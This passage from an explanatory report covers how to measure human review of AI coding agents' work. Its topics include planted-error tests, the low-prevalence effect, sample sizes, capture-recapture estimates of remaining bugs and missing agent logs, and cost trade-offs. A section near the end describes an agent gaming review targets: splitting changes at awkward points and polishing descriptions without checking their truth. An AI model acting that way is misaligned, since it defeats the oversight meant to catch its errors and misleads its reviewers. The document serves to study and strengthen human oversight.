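| Several, if developers become more accurate | 20% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Splitting the work halves the miss rate in both of the lower rows, but sensitivity improves only in the last.

In the experiment with entrance-exam problems, people missed fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw the model's reasoning trace. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.54 for the arguments and 0.57 for the trace, so the arguments seem to have made people more willing to reject answers without making them better at telling right from wrong.

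Suspicion may still be the right policy. If a missed fault costs the shop $1,000 and a needless rejection costs $50, a developer should reject any change with more than about a 5% chance of being faulty (50/1,050). But a test that scores only the errors found will reward suspicion no matter how many correct changes the developer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends including material that is surprising but true. For the shop, that could be a correct change that handles refunds in an unusual way.

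### Rare errors

Half the jobs in the shop's test are faulty, but at work perhaps one in 20 is. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of faults at work than in the test, because people who search images miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

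Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that earlier research consistently explains the low-prevalence effect mainly by a change in criterion, meaning that people who rarely see a target want more evidence before they say one is present. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering.

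If people reviewing agents' work also miss more errors when errors are rare, many experiments underestimate how many errors people miss. When people judged summaries of a web agent's traces, they missed 46% of its errors, but at least half of the results they judged were wrong. They might miss a larger share in everyday use if errors are rarer there.

None of this research tested code review. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among 12 shapes and took about three seconds to decide that there was none, whereas a developer spends minutes on a change and has to work out what an error would look like. The effect may also depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they were told how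 they had done. Developers often learn of a missed fault weeks later or never, which might weaken the effect. It seems likely that developers also miss more errors when errors are rare, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

The shop could test developers at a realistic error rate by planting errors in their ordinary work. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was not real. For code, the shop would need a safeguard that removes each planted error after the developer's decision, even if the developer approved it.

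Hidden tests may also improve the reviewing they measure. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets, or a mix of displays with and without them, and gave feedback on the additions. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. But an added target mostly helped people find targets of the same kind, so planting reversed conditions might help developers notice reversed conditions but not unauthorised edits.

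### What a small sample allows

Suppose the developers find all 30 errors in a test. If their true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰, assuming the errors are independent. That chance falls to 5% when m is 9.5%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%:

| Planted errors, all found | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
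| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For all but the smallest samples, dividing 3 by the number of errors gives nearly the same answer.

Comparing two forms takes more data. If splitting reduces misses from 40% to 20%, the shop needs about 80 decisions on faulty work in each form for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and the planned test provides that many. To detect a reduction from 40% to 30%, the shop would need about 360 in each form. These numbers assume independent decisions, but one careless developer can miss many errors. Having 16 developers review 20 jobs each is therefore better than having eight review 40 each.

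The same caution applies to an agent's approval record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that 9 approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 are both approval rates of 90%, but the smaller sample is much less precise. The 95% intervals are roughly 60% to 98% for the smaller sample and 83% to 94% for the larger one. For rare and serious failures, a team may never collect enough cases, and the book concludes that in that case a clean local record cannot justify giving the agent more freedom.

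### Errors nobody planted

Two people can also estimate how many real errors remain in a piece of work by reviewing it separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or half. If they also found half of all the errors, their 10 are half of the total:

N = (n₁ × n₂)/m = (12 × 10)/6 = 20

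Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each person found, and m is the number they both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Biologists call this method *capture-recapture*. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in a second catch are marked.

An estimate from so few errors is rough. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range as well as a single number. With a standard correction for small counts, the estimate is 19.4 errors, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 25. The reviewers have already found 16, so between zero and nine could remain.

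The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that no error is harder to find than another. Similar reviewers tend to overlook the same things, which breaks these assumptions and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the work really contains 40 errors, of which 20 concern tax rules that neither reviewer knows. If they find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, the formula still gives a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so the estimate is that 4 errors remain, when 24 do. Reviewers who talk to each other also make the estimate too low, because their lists overlap more. If one checks only the calculations and the other only the e-mails, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

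Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with the known number of defects in the NASA documents and found that the estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four reviewers, none of the six methods they tried was satisfactory, and with three, the best method's estimate was typically 27% too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates. Because the method tends to underestimate, a team with two reviewers can use it to justify looking further, but a low estimate doesn't justify stopping.

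Four AI reviewers cost little, but they may not be independent. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models tended to name the same limitations of medical research papers, while human experts generally named different ones.

Pairing a person with an AI reviewer can also make capture-recapture underestimate the number of bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used a set of bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code was merged. The model claude-opus-5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Out of 100 such bugs, people would find 50 and the model about 72, with about 40 found by both. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of 90. Since people and the model together would find 82, the estimate would be that 8 remain, when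 18 actually do.

The formula can also overestimate the total when people and agents look for different things. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole code repositories, and the best configuration found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Yet a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the agents' other findings as real bugs. With so little overlap, the formula's total would probably be far too high.

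Capture-recapture can also estimate how many of an agent's actions are missing from its logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this on a system whose logging components failed together. With two logs affected by the same failures, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs (another 23 were excluded because of technical problems). Adding a record of the system's final state raised the count to 269. In related simulations, wrong estimates could not be identified from the output. A team therefore has to judge whether its logs or reviewers are independent by examining how they work.

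Once the work is in use, customer reports provide another estimate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of faults that users have encountered exactly once by the total number of encounters. If customers report 100 refund problems and six of the underlying faults appear only once, the chance that the next report concerns an unknown fault is about 6%. This estimate tends to be slightly too high, which is safer than too low, but it covers only faults that customers notice and report.

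### Escaped errors and throughput

Here is an invented example of what better review might cost. With design A, the shop's developers review 40 changes a week. With design B, which uses smaller batches and more evidence, they review 30. In both cases, 5% of the changes are faulty:

| Per week | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 40 | 30 |
| Faulty changes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 20% |
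| Escaped errors | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sound changes | 38 | 28.5 |

Design B lets 0.5 fewer errors escape each week than design A. Of this reduction, 0.2 comes from doing less, because reviewing ten fewer changes under design A would already reduce escapes from 0.8 to 0.6. The other 0.3 comes from better review of the remaining 30 changes. (Calculating the effect of better review first would attribute 0.4 to it and 0.1 to doing less.) Escaped errors per 100 changes fall from 2 to 1, and the lower output doesn't affect this figure.

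The shop also gives up 9.5 sound changes a week, or 19 for each escaped error it prevents. If a sound change is worth $200, design B pays off only if an escaped error costs more than $3,800 on average. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would delay some sound changes under either design.

The average cost of an error may also differ between the designs. Suppose the faults fall into three kinds, and small batches make it harder to notice when two parts deduct the same charge:

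| Kind of fault | Share of faults | Cost per escape | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B | Weekly cost, A | Weekly cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong wording in an e-mail | 60% | $50 | 50% | 15% | $30 | $7 |
| Reversed condition | 30% | $1,000 | 30% | 20% | $180 | $90 |
| Same charge deducted twice | 10% | $10,000 | 10% | 50% | $200 | $750 |
| All faults | 100% | | 40% | 20% | $410 | $847 |

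Design B still lets fewer than half as many errors escape, but they cost the shop twice as much.

The cost per escape includes the harm before anyone notices, the expense of undoing the change, and any harm that remains afterwards. If the shop could find and reverse a double deduction within a day, the cost might fall from $10,000 to $2,000. The weekly totals would then be $250 for design A and $247 for design B. Making errors easier to undo removes nearly all of the difference in this example, so the shop could choose the design with the higher output.

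### One score or a profile

*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score for an agent's verifiability, defined as the expected agreement between people's judgements of its work and the correct judgements, measured for example by accuracy. The definition is clear, and the shop's test could measure this. But accuracy depends heavily on how much of the work is faulty. A developer who approves everything unread scores 50% in the test, where half the jobs are faulty, but would score 95% at work if only one change in 20 were faulty.

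*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related objection. People can perform equally well overall with two kinds of AI assistance, even if one of them changes how much evidence they require and therefore what kind of mistakes they make.

A weekly cost in dollars is a better single score if a team has to choose between two designs, because it takes severity into account. It also depends on the team's own guesses about costs and its own mix of faults, so it is a poor way to compare companies. A profile is more useful for that, and for finding out what to improve. For each form of the work, it could include:

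- the miss rate for each kind of error, with the number of errors tested
- the false-alarm rate
- the typical review time, and how often reviewers ran out of time
- average confidence in correct and incorrect decisions
- the share of missed errors that the team could still have undone when it would normally discover them

The profile should also state who the reviewers were and how much time they had.

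### Meeting a target without improving review

If the shop limits pull requests to 200 lines, an agent can split a 600-line change at lines 200 and 400, in the middle of a calculation. Each piece meets the limit, but the developer has to keep all three open to understand any of them. If the shop requires a clear description, the agent can polish the text without checking whether it is true. If managers reward quick reviews, developers can approve changes after a glance.

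Targets for reviewers have similar problems. Some organisations set upper and lower limits on how many defects an inspection should find in a document of a given size. Briand and colleagues warn that this may tempt inspectors to find only "a passing number", whatever the document's quality. A score based on planted errors might teach developers to recognise the planted ones, or to reject anything unusual.

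People who run the test can also make it easier without meaning to, for example by leaving out errors that take a long time to prepare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how automatic checks can appear to improve because they no longer cover the places where failures occur.

Even reviewers' satisfaction is a risky target, because a team that keeps only the popular features could remove the most effective ones. The same book cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, in which some interfaces made people think before they accepted an AI's advice. These interfaces reduced overreliance where explanations had not, but people liked the most effective ones least.

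The shop can reduce these problems by using the planted-error test to check its everyday targets. If the average pull request shrinks from 600 lines to 150 but the miss rate stays the same, the agent is probably splitting its work in the wrong places. The shop should also change the errors from one test to the next and keep individual results out of pay reviews. In the United States, by contrast, airport screeners whose monthly results on fictitious images fall below a standard must take remedial training, which gives them a reason to learn what those images look like.

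### Why there are few such tests of agents' work

Evidence from tests like this is scarce for agents that work on their own for hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, from August 2026, says that nearly all the experimental evidence it uses on human oversight predates such agents, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings carry over. Deciding whether to accept one suggested function is much easier than reviewing a run in which the agent edited several files, ran commands and changed its plan.

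In the same month, Wang and colleagues argued that research on coding agents leaves people out. Researchers mostly measure whether an agent can complete ever harder tasks alone, usually by running tests on its code. On one widely used benchmark, agents' solutions are consistently longer than the reference solutions and therefore harder to check, but the success rate does not reflect this.

Wang and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that people will still have to specify what they want and evaluate the result, contrary to the expectation that AI will take over programming entirely. They also argue that agents trained only to work alone will not automatically become good collaborators, in response to the proposal to improve capabilities first and leave human concerns to product designers.

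They also respond to the objection that studies with people cost too much by suggesting cheaper substitutes, such as automatic measures of code complexity and simulated users. They acknowledge, though, that today's simulated users are too uniform and too cooperative. A simulated reviewer would be a doubtful replacement for a person in measuring reviewability, because the results of *PROBE* suggest that agents and people notice different bugs, so they probably miss different ones too.

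The time required is a weak objection for short jobs, since many companies can spare 80 hours for reviewing, but it is a stronger one for long jobs. If an agent's work takes three hours to review, the same 320 decisions would require 960 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person. Planting several errors in each job would reduce the hours needed, but a developer who finds one error may start looking harder for the rest.
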